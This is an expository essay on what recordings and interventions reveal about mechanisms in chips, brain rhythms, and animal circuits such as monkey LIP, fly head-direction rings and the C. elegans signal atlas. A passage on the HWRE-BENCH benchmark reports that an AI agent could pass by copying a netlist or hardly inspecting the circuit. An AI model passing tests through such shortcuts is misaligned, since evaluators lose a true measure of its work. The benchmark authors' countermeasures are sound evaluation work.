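They first divide the gates into groups. Connections are usually denser within a module than between modules, and related gates often lie close together. The bits of one register tend to have similar circuits around them and to share control signals. In the 6502, for example, one signal makes all eight bits of the accumulator load a new value.

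Next they identify what each group does, often by comparing it with a library of known circuits. Chains of carries suggest arithmetic, and certain patterns of XOR gates suggest adders. The connections also give clues to the order of the wires. In an eight-bit adder, the lowest digit of an input can affect all eight digits of the sum, because a carry can pass through every position, while the highest digit can affect only the highest digit of the sum and the final carry.

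The engineers can now test their guess by simulating the circuit or by using a program called a solver to check whether any input makes the circuit and a standard adder give different answers. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the guess is correct for every possible input.

The field has a workable approach but no reliable automatic procedure. Karadağ and colleagues describe the last steps, working out the algorithm that the modules carry out together and interpreting its purpose, as largely unexplored. Human experts still have to interpret and check the results along the way. Many of the automatic methods assume a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for a chip reconstructed from photographs. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 publications they surveyed, mostly because the necessary materials were unavailable.

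Correlation can be useful here too, if the engineers control what they correlate. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit depends on a file the user loads, and manufacturers seldom reveal what each bit of the file does. In an early approach, researchers created many designs and correlated the bits in the resulting files with the components each design used. One such study reported recovering 80 per cent of one kind of programmable connection, but only 14 per cent of another. Later researchers improved the method by creating files that switched on a single component at a time. In both cases, the researchers chose the designs, so the correlations came from an intervention. Jonas and Kording had no such control when they recorded three fixed games.

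### An AI agent and an unlabelled layout

AI agents can now do some of this work by themselves. In *HWRE-BENCH*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the layout of a circuit with about 1,900 gates. They had removed all internal names and shuffled the order of the parts. Most gates need several transistors, so the circuit is probably larger than the 6502.

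The circuit calculates a function called softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. If m is the largest number in the list, the share of xᵢ is

e^(xᵢ − m) / [e^(x₁ − m) + … + e^(xₙ − m)]

The agent finished in less than ten minutes. It extracted a netlist, corrected an error in its extraction and probed the circuit in simulation. It identified the search for the largest number, the summing of exponentials and the final scaling. It then wrote a new description of the design, which matched the original on every output in each of more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

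Zhou and colleagues warn that the match itself does not prove understanding, because an agent could match the original just as well by copying the netlist into the required format. The better evidence is that the agent correctly named the steps of the calculation.

A second experiment showed that an agent's success rate can stay similar when its method changes. Zhou and colleagues gave a different agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a netlist with eight deliberate defects and a specification of how the circuit should behave. The agent had to write tests to expose the defects. In one version of the task, 33 per cent of its steps analysed the netlist, and it succeeded in 6 of 9 valid runs. Zhou and colleagues then shortened the instructions, described the circuit as a black box and asked for a reference model. Netlist analysis fell to 2 per cent of the agent's steps, and it succeeded in 3 of 5 runs.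 It now wrote a model from the specification and compared the circuit's behaviour with the model's.

So few runs could have revealed only a very large difference in success. But the agent clearly could pass while hardly looking at the circuit's structure. Zhou and colleagues therefore favour tasks whose answers are not in the netlist, such as producing a version of the design with new settings, and they give no credit for a copied netlist. This is close to requiring an explanation to predict the effects of new changes.

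In one such task, an agent had to write software to operate an undocumented device, given its layout. GPT-6.1-sol completed two valid runs, passing all 30 hidden tests after 14 minutes in one and 12 of them after 71 minutes in the other. The agent can evidently learn enough from a layout to control an unfamiliar device, but not reliably.

The engineers and the agents succeed by combining the circuit's structure with free experimentation and a prior theory of digital logic. They know that gates, registers and adders exist, so they can recognise these parts in the wiring and test whether they are right. Jonas and Kording had the structure and could experiment freely, but their analyses did not use the theory. Researchers who study artificial networks also have every weight and can change anything in the network, but they have no library of known parts as complete as the one engineers have for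 circuits.

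## Brain rhythms: recorded and driven

Most of the chip's rhythms were by-products of loops in a program, but the chip could not work without its clock. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the brain's rhythms are more like those by-products or the clock. They can now drive oscillations as well as record them, so oscillations are a good test of what researchers can learn about a mechanism from large-scale signals.

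Researchers group brain rhythms by frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Theta is roughly 3 to 8 Hz, alpha and beta together cover about 8 to 30 Hz, and gamma is about 30 to 80 Hz, though the limits vary between studies.

### How cells make a rhythm and how it reaches an electrode

Excitatory neurons make the cells they connect to more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. A loop of the two is enough to produce a rhythm, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in a review of *Rhythms of the Brain*, a book by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. An excitatory cell fires and sets off an inhibitory cell, which then silences the excitatory cell. The inhibitory cell loses its input and falls silent, so the excitatory cell can fire again if its stimulus is still there. If each round takes 25 milliseconds, the loop runs at 40 Hz. *Phase-locking patterns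 underlying effective communication in exact firing rate models* (Reyner-Parra and Huguet, 2022) models gamma rhythms this way, with large populations in place of single cells.

A local field potential (LFP) is the summed effect of currents flowing across the membranes of all active cells. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a more blurred version of this sum, the EEG.

Cells that act together contribute more to the sum than cells that don't. Suppose 10,000 cells each contribute a 40 Hz signal of size 1. If they are all in step, the total has size 10,000. If their timing is random, their signals mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 = 100. So 100 cells in step produce about as large a signal as the other 9,900 combined when those have random timing, and a strong rhythm in a recording may come from a small minority of cells.

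A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalls a brain scientist's comparison with a football stadium. Someone standing outside cannot make out any conversation but can easily tell when a team has scored, because its fans start singing together.

### A time frame and a control signal

Buzsáki thinks rhythms give the brain a time frame. The review tentatively illustrates this with a snake bite on the foot. The sight of the snake reaches the brain well before the pain, but the brain has to combine them into one event. If a rhythm divides time into short intervals, the brain can treat signals from the same interval as belonging together.

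The brain is unlikely to have a single clock like the chip's. Nerve fibres conduct signals at between 0.5 and 100 metres per second, according to Groh and Gazzaniga (2003) in *How the brain keeps time*. A tick would therefore take between 1 and 200 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres, while a 40 Hz cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. They suggest that brain areas may instead acknowledge each other's messages, as computers on the internet do. Buzsáki's idea is easier to defend for rhythms within a region or between a few regions.

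Buzsáki's evidence includes flashes so faint that people notice only half of them. Whether someone notices a flash depends on whether it comes at the peak or trough of the rhythm in the relevant brain area. This shows that the area's sensitivity rises and falls with the rhythm, but the brain may gain nothing from this variation.

Buzsáki's argument from the ratio of gamma to theta frequency is weaker, because the usual frequency ranges allow ratios from about 4 to more than 20. He puts the ratio at about seven, which would allow seven gamma cycles in each theta cycle, and links this to the old estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory.

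Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at MIT, thinks rhythms help control working memory, which holds information in mind for use. In *Thoughts are an Emergent Property* (2023), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he says that people can control their thoughts only if the brain has some controlling signal, and that alpha and beta rhythms are a good candidate. In his theory of "spatial computing", he proposes that spikes carry the remembered items, while slower rhythms determine where in a brain area neurons can be active.

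Miller recalls that neuroscientists used to dismiss oscillations as the hum of a car engine, which shows that the engine is running but doesn't make it run. Miller replies that neurons sit in the electric fields of other neurons. As these fields fluctuate, they move each cell closer to or further from its firing threshold, so Miller thinks the fluctuations inevitably play a role. The physics supports some effect on firing, but experiments must determine whether it is large enough to matter.

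### Communication through coherence

The best-known theory of what gamma does comes from the neuroscientist Pascal Fries. It addresses a routing problem. A neuron in a higher visual area receives input from groups of cells that respond to different objects, and it has to pass on the object the animal is attending to. *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015) sets out Fries's proposed mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

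1. The cells that represent the attended object fire in synchronized bursts, so their spikes reach the receiving neurons together.
2. The burst excites the receiving neurons so quickly that they fire before local inhibition can stop them.
3. Inhibition then shuts the receiving neurons down for most of the cycle.
4. When it wears off, the next burst from the same group arrives, so the receiver falls into step with the sender.
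5. Spikes from competing groups tend to arrive during the inhibition and have little effect.

Attention gives the chosen group of neurons a stronger and slightly faster gamma rhythm, which helps it bring the receiver into step with that rhythm. Fries calls the theory communication through coherence. Coherence measures how consistently two signals keep in step at a given frequency, on a scale from 0 to 1.

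The mechanism can work in principle, but only under certain conditions. Akam and Kullmann found in a mathematical model that the mechanism becomes much less accurate when competing groups of neurons oscillate independently in the same frequency band (*Efficient “Communication through Coherence” Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, 2012). For example, if the chosen group fires at 40 Hz and a competitor at 42 Hz, the competitor's bursts drift into the receiver's open window twice a second.

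Recordings give the theory some support. Several studies found that when an animal attends to a stimulus, gamma coherence rises between V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a later one. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* calls the evidence for the theory circumstantial and says definitive causal evidence is lacking.

### Synchrony and frequency in the wrong places

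An older theory holds that synchrony binds the parts of an object together. Researchers tested it with plaids, patterns made of two sets of moving stripes. A viewer sees either one moving surface or two sets of stripes sliding over each other, depending on the details of the pattern. If synchrony binds features, cells that respond to the two sets should fire together more when the viewer sees one surface. An earlier study had reported this. Thiele and Stoner (2003) recorded from an area of the monkey brain that processes motion and found no consistent relation between synchrony and how the plaid appeared to move. This evidence is correlational too, but it counts against the theory because the predicted correlation was missing.

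Ray and Maunsell (2010), in *Differences in gamma frequencies across visual cortex restrict their possible use*, showed monkeys images of varying contrast and recorded from V1. Gamma frequency rose steadily with contrast and followed quick changes in it. When contrast varied across a large image, sites only 400 micrometres apart had significantly different frequencies. An object partly in shadow would therefore produce gamma rhythms at several frequencies at once. Two groups of cells oscillating at 40 and 44 Hz would drift through every phase relation four times a second. Ray and Maunsell conclude that gamma is a poor candidate for binding or communication, at least in V1, and that it arises from local interactions between excitation and inhibition.

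A possible answer is that connected oscillators pull on each other. In a standard textbook model, the phase difference φ between two oscillators changes as

dφ/dt = 2πΔf − K sin φ

where Δf is the difference between their natural frequencies and K the strength of the coupling. If 2πΔf is smaller than K, they settle into a fixed relation and run at the same frequency. If it is somewhat larger, they drift but spend more time near one phase difference than the others. *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1* reports recordings from two monkeys, with probes 1 to 6 millimetres apart, in which frequency differences regulated how well sites synchronized. Ray and Maunsell's result therefore limits synchrony in V1 but doesn't rule it out. The reply also explains synchrony by contrast, distance and wiring, which would produce it whether or not the brain used it for anything.

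### Coherence as a result of communication

In *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication*, Schneider (2021) reverses Fries's order of cause and effect. When a neuron in one area fires, it produces currents in nearby cells and in the distant cells it connects to. Electrodes in both areas therefore pick up traces of the same spikes, which makes the two signals coherent.

A simplified version of the argument takes one line. Let P be the power of the sender's signal at some frequency, w the strength of the connection and N the power of the receiver's own, unrelated activity. The coherence C is then

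C = w²P / (w²P + N)

If w = 0.2 and N = 1, C is about 0.04 at a frequency where P = 1. If the sender has a strong rhythm at 20 Hz, with P = 25, C is 0.5 there. The recordings would show a clear peak of coherence at 20 Hz, even though the connection passes on the same fraction of the signal at every frequency and the receiver's sensitivity to input never changes.

Schneider and colleagues found that changes in the power of the sending area's rhythm explained prominent changes in coherence between frontal and parietal cortex, and between V1 and the relay that supplies its visual input. They also silenced neurons in a receiving area, and the results, together with simulations, indicated that coherence depends mainly on incoming signals and much less on whether the receiver's spikes synchronize with them.

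The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) compares coherence to someone calling across a street. The sounds on the two sides are coherent whether the person being called understands the call, doesn't know the language, or hears only a passing truck.

Attention's effect on coherence is harder to explain by power, because the studies of V1 and V4 found higher coherence with attention but no difference in power. They also found that attention raised V1's gamma frequency, and *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* attributes the higher coherence to this change.

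On Schneider's account, coherence can still show that two areas are connected and at which frequencies the sender is active. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes a model of V1 and the neighbouring area V2 in which communication is strongest at the frequencies where coherence peaks, because both arise from the same circuit mechanism. Coherence would then be a good indicator of communication, though not its cause.

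*Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* (Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues, 2026) compared proposed mechanisms with whole-brain recordings from people. Comparisons like this can show which theories fit the data, but more recordings are unlikely to decide between Fries and Schneider, because both predict that communicating areas will be coherent.

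A neuroscientist commenting on Astral Codex Ten writes that bats have no apparent theta rhythm in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, yet their hippocampus functions normally. Whatever theta contributes in rats, a mammal can evidently navigate without a continuous theta rhythm.

### Driving cells with light

In optogenetics, researchers make selected neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and then switch those neurons on or off with light. Cardin and colleagues (2009) used this method to test where gamma comes from in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They flashed light at 8 to 200 Hz to activate fast-spiking inhibitory cells in some mice and excitatory cells in others. Driving the inhibitory cells strengthened the LFP most in the gamma range, while driving the excitatory cells strengthened only slower rhythms. This is good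 causal evidence that inhibitory cells help generate gamma.

Cardin and colleagues also moved a whisker at different points in the artificial gamma cycle. The size and precision of the cortex's response depended on when the touch signal arrived, so the timing of inhibition matters, as Fries's theory requires. But the light made many inhibitory cells fire together, perhaps more tightly than they normally do, so the natural gamma rhythm may not have the same effect.

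Siegle and Wilson (2014) left the natural rhythm in place and timed their intervention to it. Mice ran a maze in which they first had to learn where a reward was and later use that information. A computer tracked theta in the hippocampus and triggered brief inhibition at either its peak or its trough. Performance improved when inhibition came at the peak while the mice were learning the location, or at the trough while they were using what they had learned.

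A crude disturbance of the circuit would probably have impaired the mice's performance, and its effects would have been unlikely to depend on both the phase and the task. The experiment is strong evidence that spikes at different points in the theta cycle contribute to different processes, but it doesn't show that the summed rhythm organises those processes. Theta may only mark the times at which different inputs reach the hippocampus. In that case, a researcher could use the rhythm to tell when each input arrives, even if the cells don't use it.

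Sharp-wave ripples are brief bursts of fast oscillation in the hippocampus, at about 80 to 140 Hz. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten cites two experiments on them. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) suppressed ripples while rats slept and found that the rats later did much worse on a spatial memory task. Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) found that lengthening ripples improved memory performance and shortening them impaired it. Ripples clearly matter for memory, but each one is also a burst of spikes from many cells, and suppressing it removes those spikes along with the oscillation. The experiments therefore can't show whether the bursts would work as well without the regular rhythm.

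### Does current through the scalp move neurons?

Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) is a gentler way to impose a rhythm. Researchers attach electrodes to the scalp and pass a weak current that alternates at the frequency they want to strengthen. Studies in people often give inconsistent results, and critics have doubted whether the current affects neurons at all. Much of it flows through the skin without entering the brain. *Transcranial electrical stimulation* explains that sceptics have attributed changes in behaviour to placebo effects, stimulation of the skin or poor research practices.

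Recordings from animals have answered part of this objection. *Induced neural phase precession through exogenous electric fields* reports on 81 neurons in one awake monkey. Currents at 10 and 20 Hz each made more than half of the neurons fire in time with the stimulation, without significantly changing how often they fired. The current could still have acted indirectly, by making the skin tingle rhythmically and driving the brain through the sense of touch. Vieira, Krause and Pack (2020), in *tACS entrains neural activity while somatosensory input is blocked*, blocked this sensory input and found that neurons still fired in time with the current.

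However, the current doesn't always strengthen a rhythm. In *Brain stimulation competes with ongoing oscillations for control of spike timing*, Krause, Vieira and colleagues (2022) applied a 5 Hz current to monkeys while recording from V4, where many neurons already fire in time with a 5 Hz rhythm. Of 157 neurons, 17 fired more consistently at the same point in the cycle during stimulation, and 47 fired less consistently. The current strengthened this locking only in neurons that had little of it to begin with.

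| Area and frequency of current | Neurons | Median locking without current | Median locking with current |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, 5 Hz | 157 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| V4, 20 Hz | 123 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| Hippocampus, 5 Hz | 21 | 0.008 | 0.040 |

One V4 neuron had a locking of 0.159 without current, about 0 with a current of 1 milliampere, and 0.158 with 2 milliamperes. This can happen if the current adds a wave that is exactly out of step with the neuron's own rhythm. If the two are the same size at 1 milliampere, they cancel. At 2 milliamperes, the added wave is twice as large, which leaves a wave of the original size with the opposite timing. This calculation predicts that the point in the cycle at which the neuron tended to fire would shift by 180 degrees, but it shifted by 108.

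A researcher who saw only the locking at 0 and 2 milliamperes would have concluded that the current did nothing to this neuron. In a study of people, a researcher who stimulates at 5 Hz and sees memory improve might attribute the improvement to a stronger rhythm when the current had weakened it. Still, tACS can change when neurons fire while leaving their average rate about the same, which most interventions can't do. Krause and colleagues showed this change in timing in monkeys that were only looking at a fixed point, so their results don't show whether it affects what the brain computes.

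### Flicker at 40 Hz

A light that flickers 40 times a second makes neurons in the visual cortex fire at that frequency, which is in the gamma range. The flicker became a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in which gamma waves are weaker than normal and a protein called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. *Optimal flickering light stimulation for entraining gamma waves in the human brain* describes the original result by Iaccarino and colleagues. In mice bred to develop amyloid-beta, 40 Hz flicker for an hour a day over a week reduced the amount of the protein in the visual cortex.

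*Gamma frequency light flicker regulates amyloid precursor protein trafficking* reports a similar effect in another strain of mice, APP/PS1. Flicker at 80 Hz, with twice as many flashes, didn't significantly reduce amyloid, so the effect depended on the frequency of the light, not just the amount of stimulation.

Other researchers could not reproduce the benefit. *Gamma sensory entrainment for cognitive improvement in neurodegenerative diseases* describes a study that exposed both the original strain and APP/PS1 mice to the flicker, also for an hour a day over seven days. The flicker did not drive deeper brain structures, and the researchers found no obvious change in amyloid or in the brain's immune cells.

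Directly stimulating inhibitory cells has also produced conflicting results. *Intermittent Light Exposures in Humans* cites an experiment in which an hour of optogenetic stimulation roughly halved amyloid-beta in part of the hippocampus. In another study, stimulating the same general type of cell increased amyloid plaques in the basal forebrain. Both results could be right, since the brain regions differed, but together they give little support to a general rule that more gamma means less amyloid.

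In people, a pilot study of six patients found no reduction in amyloid after ten days, but it didn't check whether the patients' brain activity had followed the flicker. In a much larger trial, reported in November 2026, the company Cognito enrolled 673 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and gave them either daily 40 Hz light and sound or a sham treatment for a year. The trial missed its main goal because a combined score for cognition and daily function did not differ between the groups.

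Cognito reports that among the 395 participants with mild disease, a subgroup chosen in advance, decline was 47 per cent slower on one clinical scale and 56 per cent slower on a measure of daily function. Cognito did not adjust the p-values, 0.004 and 0.016, for the number of comparisons. MIT's Picower Institute, where the approach originated, presents the subgroup result as a benefit in the headline *Mild Alzheimer’s patients benefit from 40Hz sensory stimulation in national clinical trial*. Because the trial failed overall, the result is better treated as a reason for another trial in people with mild disease.

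Even a clear success would be weak evidence about the purpose of gamma. Flicker and sound drive many neurons and may affect alertness, blood flow or sleep. If rhythmic firing does help to clear a protein, it helps maintain the brain, but that doesn't show that gamma helps to process what someone sees.

### Separating the rhythm from the spikes

An LFP rhythm consists largely of currents that spikes set off in other cells, so an experimenter can't simply switch it off and leave the spikes unchanged. Suppose a group of cells sends a burst of 100 spikes every 25 milliseconds, each burst lasting less than 5 milliseconds. The receiving neuron fires only if at least 50 spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds. Now the experimenter spreads the same spikes evenly over time. The 40 Hz rhythm disappears and the total number of spikes stays the same, but only 20 arrive in any 5 milliseconds, so the receiver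 stops firing. The receiver only needs spikes that arrive together, but this result could easily be mistaken for evidence that it needs the rhythm.

To test whether the regular beat or the coincidence of spikes matters, the experimenter could keep each burst tight but vary the intervals between bursts randomly from 10 to 40 milliseconds. The average interval would still be 25 milliseconds, but the peak at 40 Hz would largely disappear. If the receiver and the animal's behaviour carried on as before, the coincidence of spikes would matter and the regular beat would be a by-product. Similarly, the later version of the 6502 computes correctly when someone presses the clock button at irregular intervals.

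Bats provide something close to a natural version of this experiment. Eliav and colleagues (2018) found that neurons in the bat hippocampus fire in time with one another and with irregular rises and falls in the LFP, even without a steady theta rhythm, so coordinated timing evidently does not require an oscillation.

Fries's theory needs a separate test because it concerns the relation between two areas. The experimenter would keep the sender's spikes fixed and shift only the times at which the receiver is easy to excite. If the theory is right, a shift of half a cycle (12.5 milliseconds at 40 Hz) should block the message, a shift of a full cycle should restore it, and the animal's choices should change accordingly. If the message gets through about equally well at every shift, coherence is probably only a result of communication. The artificial inhibition would have to be no stronger than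 natural inhibition, since a strong enough pulse would block any message. The experimenter would also need to record spikes in both areas to check that the receiver's average excitability had stayed the same.

Testing Miller's claim about electric fields requires another intervention that cancels the brain's own field at a group of neurons without changing the signals they receive through synapses. If the neurons then fired at different times and the animal remembered less, the field itself would be part of the mechanism.

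## Animals in which activity, wiring and perturbation can be compared

In a few animals, researchers have recorded from a circuit and also silenced it, stimulated it or mapped its wiring. They can check a conclusion drawn from the recordings against this stronger evidence, as Jonas and Kording checked theirs against the chip's design.

### Decision signals in the monkey

In a common laboratory task, a monkey watches a patch of visual motion, judges its overall direction and reports it by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion itself. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), firing gradually rises or falls while the monkey watches, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. A cell that added up the evidence for one target would behave like this. *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Huk, Katz and Yates, 2017) describes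 how researchers used LIP activity to study decisions and also used ideas about decisions to interpret LIP activity.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas in two monkeys and then silenced each area with the drug muscimol. They used choice probability to measure how closely a neuron's firing followed the monkey's decisions. This measure compares two trials with the same motion, one in which the monkey made the choice that the neuron favours and one in which it made the other choice. The choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more in the first trial, so 0.5 means no relation.

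| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

Sensitivity is the steepness of the curve that relates the monkey's choices to the strength of the motion. A common form for this curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−ks))

where P is the probability of choosing the right-hand target, s is the strength of rightward motion and k is the sensitivity. If ks = 2, the monkey judges rightward motion correctly 88 per cent of the time. Reducing k by 68.5 per cent lowers this to 65 per cent, while reducing it by 3.7 per cent lowers it only to 87 per cent.

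The drug worked in LIP, even though the monkeys didn't get worse at judging motion. Electrodes a millimetre from the injection site showed that the cells had stopped firing, and when the monkeys could freely choose between two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often.

Simple statistics help explain why the area with the weaker correlation mattered more. Suppose that 100 neurons with independent Gaussian noise contribute equally to a total, and the sign of the total determines the choice. Each neuron's correlation with the total is 1/√100 = 0.1, which gives a choice probability of about 0.545. A weak correlation like MT's is therefore what we would expect from cells that determine a choice together. A choice probability of 0.70 requires a correlation of about 0.44, and no more than five neurons with independent noise could all correlate that strongly with one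 total. Katz and colleagues found an average of 0.70 across 96 LIP neurons, so LIP cells must largely share a signal. That signal could be a decision as it forms or a copy of a decision made in other areas.

Copies of this kind may be common. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, recorded more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice that were making visual decisions. Its brain-wide map (2025) showed activity related to the upcoming movement almost everywhere, so such activity is a poor guide to where a decision arises.

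### Whether other areas took over

The monkeys might have managed without LIP only because other areas compensated for its loss. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no change in performance within or between sessions. They also placed both targets on the side served by the silenced hemisphere, so that the other hemisphere could compensate less, and again saw no clear impairment.

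Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find compensation in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They first mapped the relevant cells in four monkeys, then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two targets had flashed first. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias then shrank and was nearly gone by the 500th trial, although the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Averaging over many trials and sessions could easily hide such a bias.

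The result only partly restores the original view of LIP. Silencing made the monkeys favour one side but did not consistently make them less sensitive to the evidence. A monkey that paid less attention to one target would show the same bias. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that LIP in the other hemisphere, which represents the evidence for both choices, was still working. They also suspect that the motion display used by Katz and colleagues discouraged monkeys from accumulating evidence, but Katz and colleagues had also found no impairment with the traditional moving dots. A stricter test would silence LIP in both hemispheres at once and focus on the first hundred trials.

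Other experiments suggest that several brain areas contribute to decisions. Silencing one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, also affected decisions. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* used a model to estimate that the monkeys then needed 31.9 per cent more evidence before committing to the affected side.

Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". The recordings correctly showed that LIP tracks decisions. Later experiments showed that monkeys can make these decisions with much of LIP silenced, but did not settle what LIP normally contributes. Combining silencing with recording may help. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice probabilities in the local field potentials of MT and V4 before and after silencing the local neurons. Any choice signal that remains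 after silencing must come from elsewhere.

### From head-direction cells to a ring

A head-direction cell fires most when an animal's head points in a particular direction. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* explains that in mammals these cells have bell-shaped tuning curves and can keep firing without sensory input. Their activity follows the animal's turns even in darkness, and their preferred directions shift together when the animal enters a new setting.

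Vision cannot be driving the cells in darkness, so something inside the brain must sustain their activity and update it as the animal turns. The shared shift suggests that the cells are coupled, but the recordings did not show any connections between them.

Theorists added a circuit that would behave in this way. Imagine n cells spaced evenly around a circle, with cell i at its preferred direction, θᵢ. Each cell excites cells with similar preferences and inhibits those with very different ones. One simple rule for the strength of the connection from cell j to cell i is

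wᵢⱼ = A cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − B

Suppose that the cells' activity forms a single "bump" around the current direction, θ₀:

rⱼ = c + a cos(θⱼ − θ₀)

Adding up everything that cell i receives from the other cells and itself gives

(nAa / 2) cos(θᵢ − θ₀) − nBc

The input is strongest at θ₀, where the activity is already strongest, so the bump can sustain itself. This holds for every θ₀, so the ring can store any direction. A second set of connections, shifted a few degrees around the circle, would deliver its strongest input slightly to one side of the bump and move it that way. If signals about turning switch these connections on, the bump follows the head. Theorists call such a circuit a ring attractor.

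The circle is only a way of ordering the cells, which in mammals are spread over several brain regions. *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation* points out that nobody has established the detailed circuit diagram in mammals, so theorists had to make many design choices without evidence. The details of such a circuit became available only later, from the fruit fly (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023, *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*).

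*Estimating orientation in natural scenes* describes "compass neurons" in the fly whose branches form a visible ring in the centre of the brain, with neighbouring cells tuned to neighbouring directions. Seelig and Jayaraman imaged these cells and saw a bump of activity move around the ring as the fly turned. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists the features that matched the theory. For instance, the bump persisted when there was nothing to see, and when the fly saw two competing landmarks, the bump locked onto one and only occasionally switched.

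This evidence was still correlational, because a ring that copied a bump from somewhere else would look much the same. Kim and colleagues (2017) therefore used light to create an artificial bump at another position on the ring. The original bump disappeared, and the circuit maintained the artificial one after the light went off. If the ring were only copying a bump from elsewhere, the original should have returned.

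Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairs of cell types in the surrounding region for connections by stimulating one type and imaging the other. They found a highly recurrent network, meaning one with many loops. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* reports that the wiring also has the structure of a ring attractor.

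The theory did not predict every detail of the wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the corresponding circuits of the fly and the locust, whose inhibitory connections follow different patterns. Both could work as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's was less affected by noise. In Marr's terms, researchers had used the recordings and the theory to identify an algorithm that insects implement in at least two ways.

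It was also unclear at first whether the fly's bump could rest anywhere on the ring or only at a limited number of positions. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex Suggests Computational Roles* notes clear jumps in the imaging data, which would fit a limited number of positions, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* argues that even a few neurons can represent a continuous range of directions.

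### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has just 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their wiring in 1986. If a wiring diagram were enough to predict how signals travel through a nervous system, this worm would be the easiest animal in which to show it.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals between neurons directly. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and also glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in a worm's head with a laser and recorded how the others responded. Data from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and 1,310 of these met a strict standard for a causal effect. An effect could pass through other neurons, so the atlas maps total causal influence rather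 than direct connections.

For a fair comparison with the wiring, Randi and colleagues simulated how a signal would spread along every path in the connectome. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger real ones. But the predictions were poor overall, as measured by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and guessing the average response for every pair gives 0. The simulation's R² was below 0, so it did worse than that guess.

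The simulation relied on assumptions about how strong each connection was and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Randi and colleagues therefore adjusted these properties to fit the measured responses, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor, which suggested that some signals did not travel through the wiring.

Three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, responded strongly to the neuron RID, although RID has only a few weak outgoing connections and the simulation predicted no response. RID can release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. In mutant worms that cannot release such molecules normally, the responses were weak or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

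These "wireless" signals are only part of the explanation, because the wiring still predicted responses poorly in the mutants, though somewhat better than in normal worms. Some of the simulation's other assumptions may be wrong. The worms were also immobilised, and the added genes made them less active than normal.

Synapse counts poorly predicted which neurons' activity rises and falls together in unstimulated worms. The simulation did somewhat better, and the atlas's measured responses did best, although their best result came from driving a selected set of six neurons. This test used causes to predict correlations, so it doesn't show that anyone could infer the causes from the correlations.

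The atlas shows the effects of activating neurons, but not the mechanism that produces them. For example, it shows that activating the neuron AVJ also activates AVD, which is active when a worm backs away from something it senses, but not what rule AVD applies to its inputs. The atlas can still be used to test models that propose such rules. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model whose neurons can be stimulated one at a time in the same way, producing a simulated map to compare with the real one.

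### Wiring with a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used both the wiring and the function of a circuit to model the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome supplied the connections and their relative strengths, and gene-expression data supplied their signs. The researchers assumed that all cells of a type are alike, which reduced the unknown values to 734. They then trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

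The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Whether cells prefer light or dark was already known for 32 cell types, and the typical prediction was right for all 32. These preferences were easier to predict, since the same wiring with random values in place of the trained ones also predicted them well. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, which required both the detailed wiring and the training.

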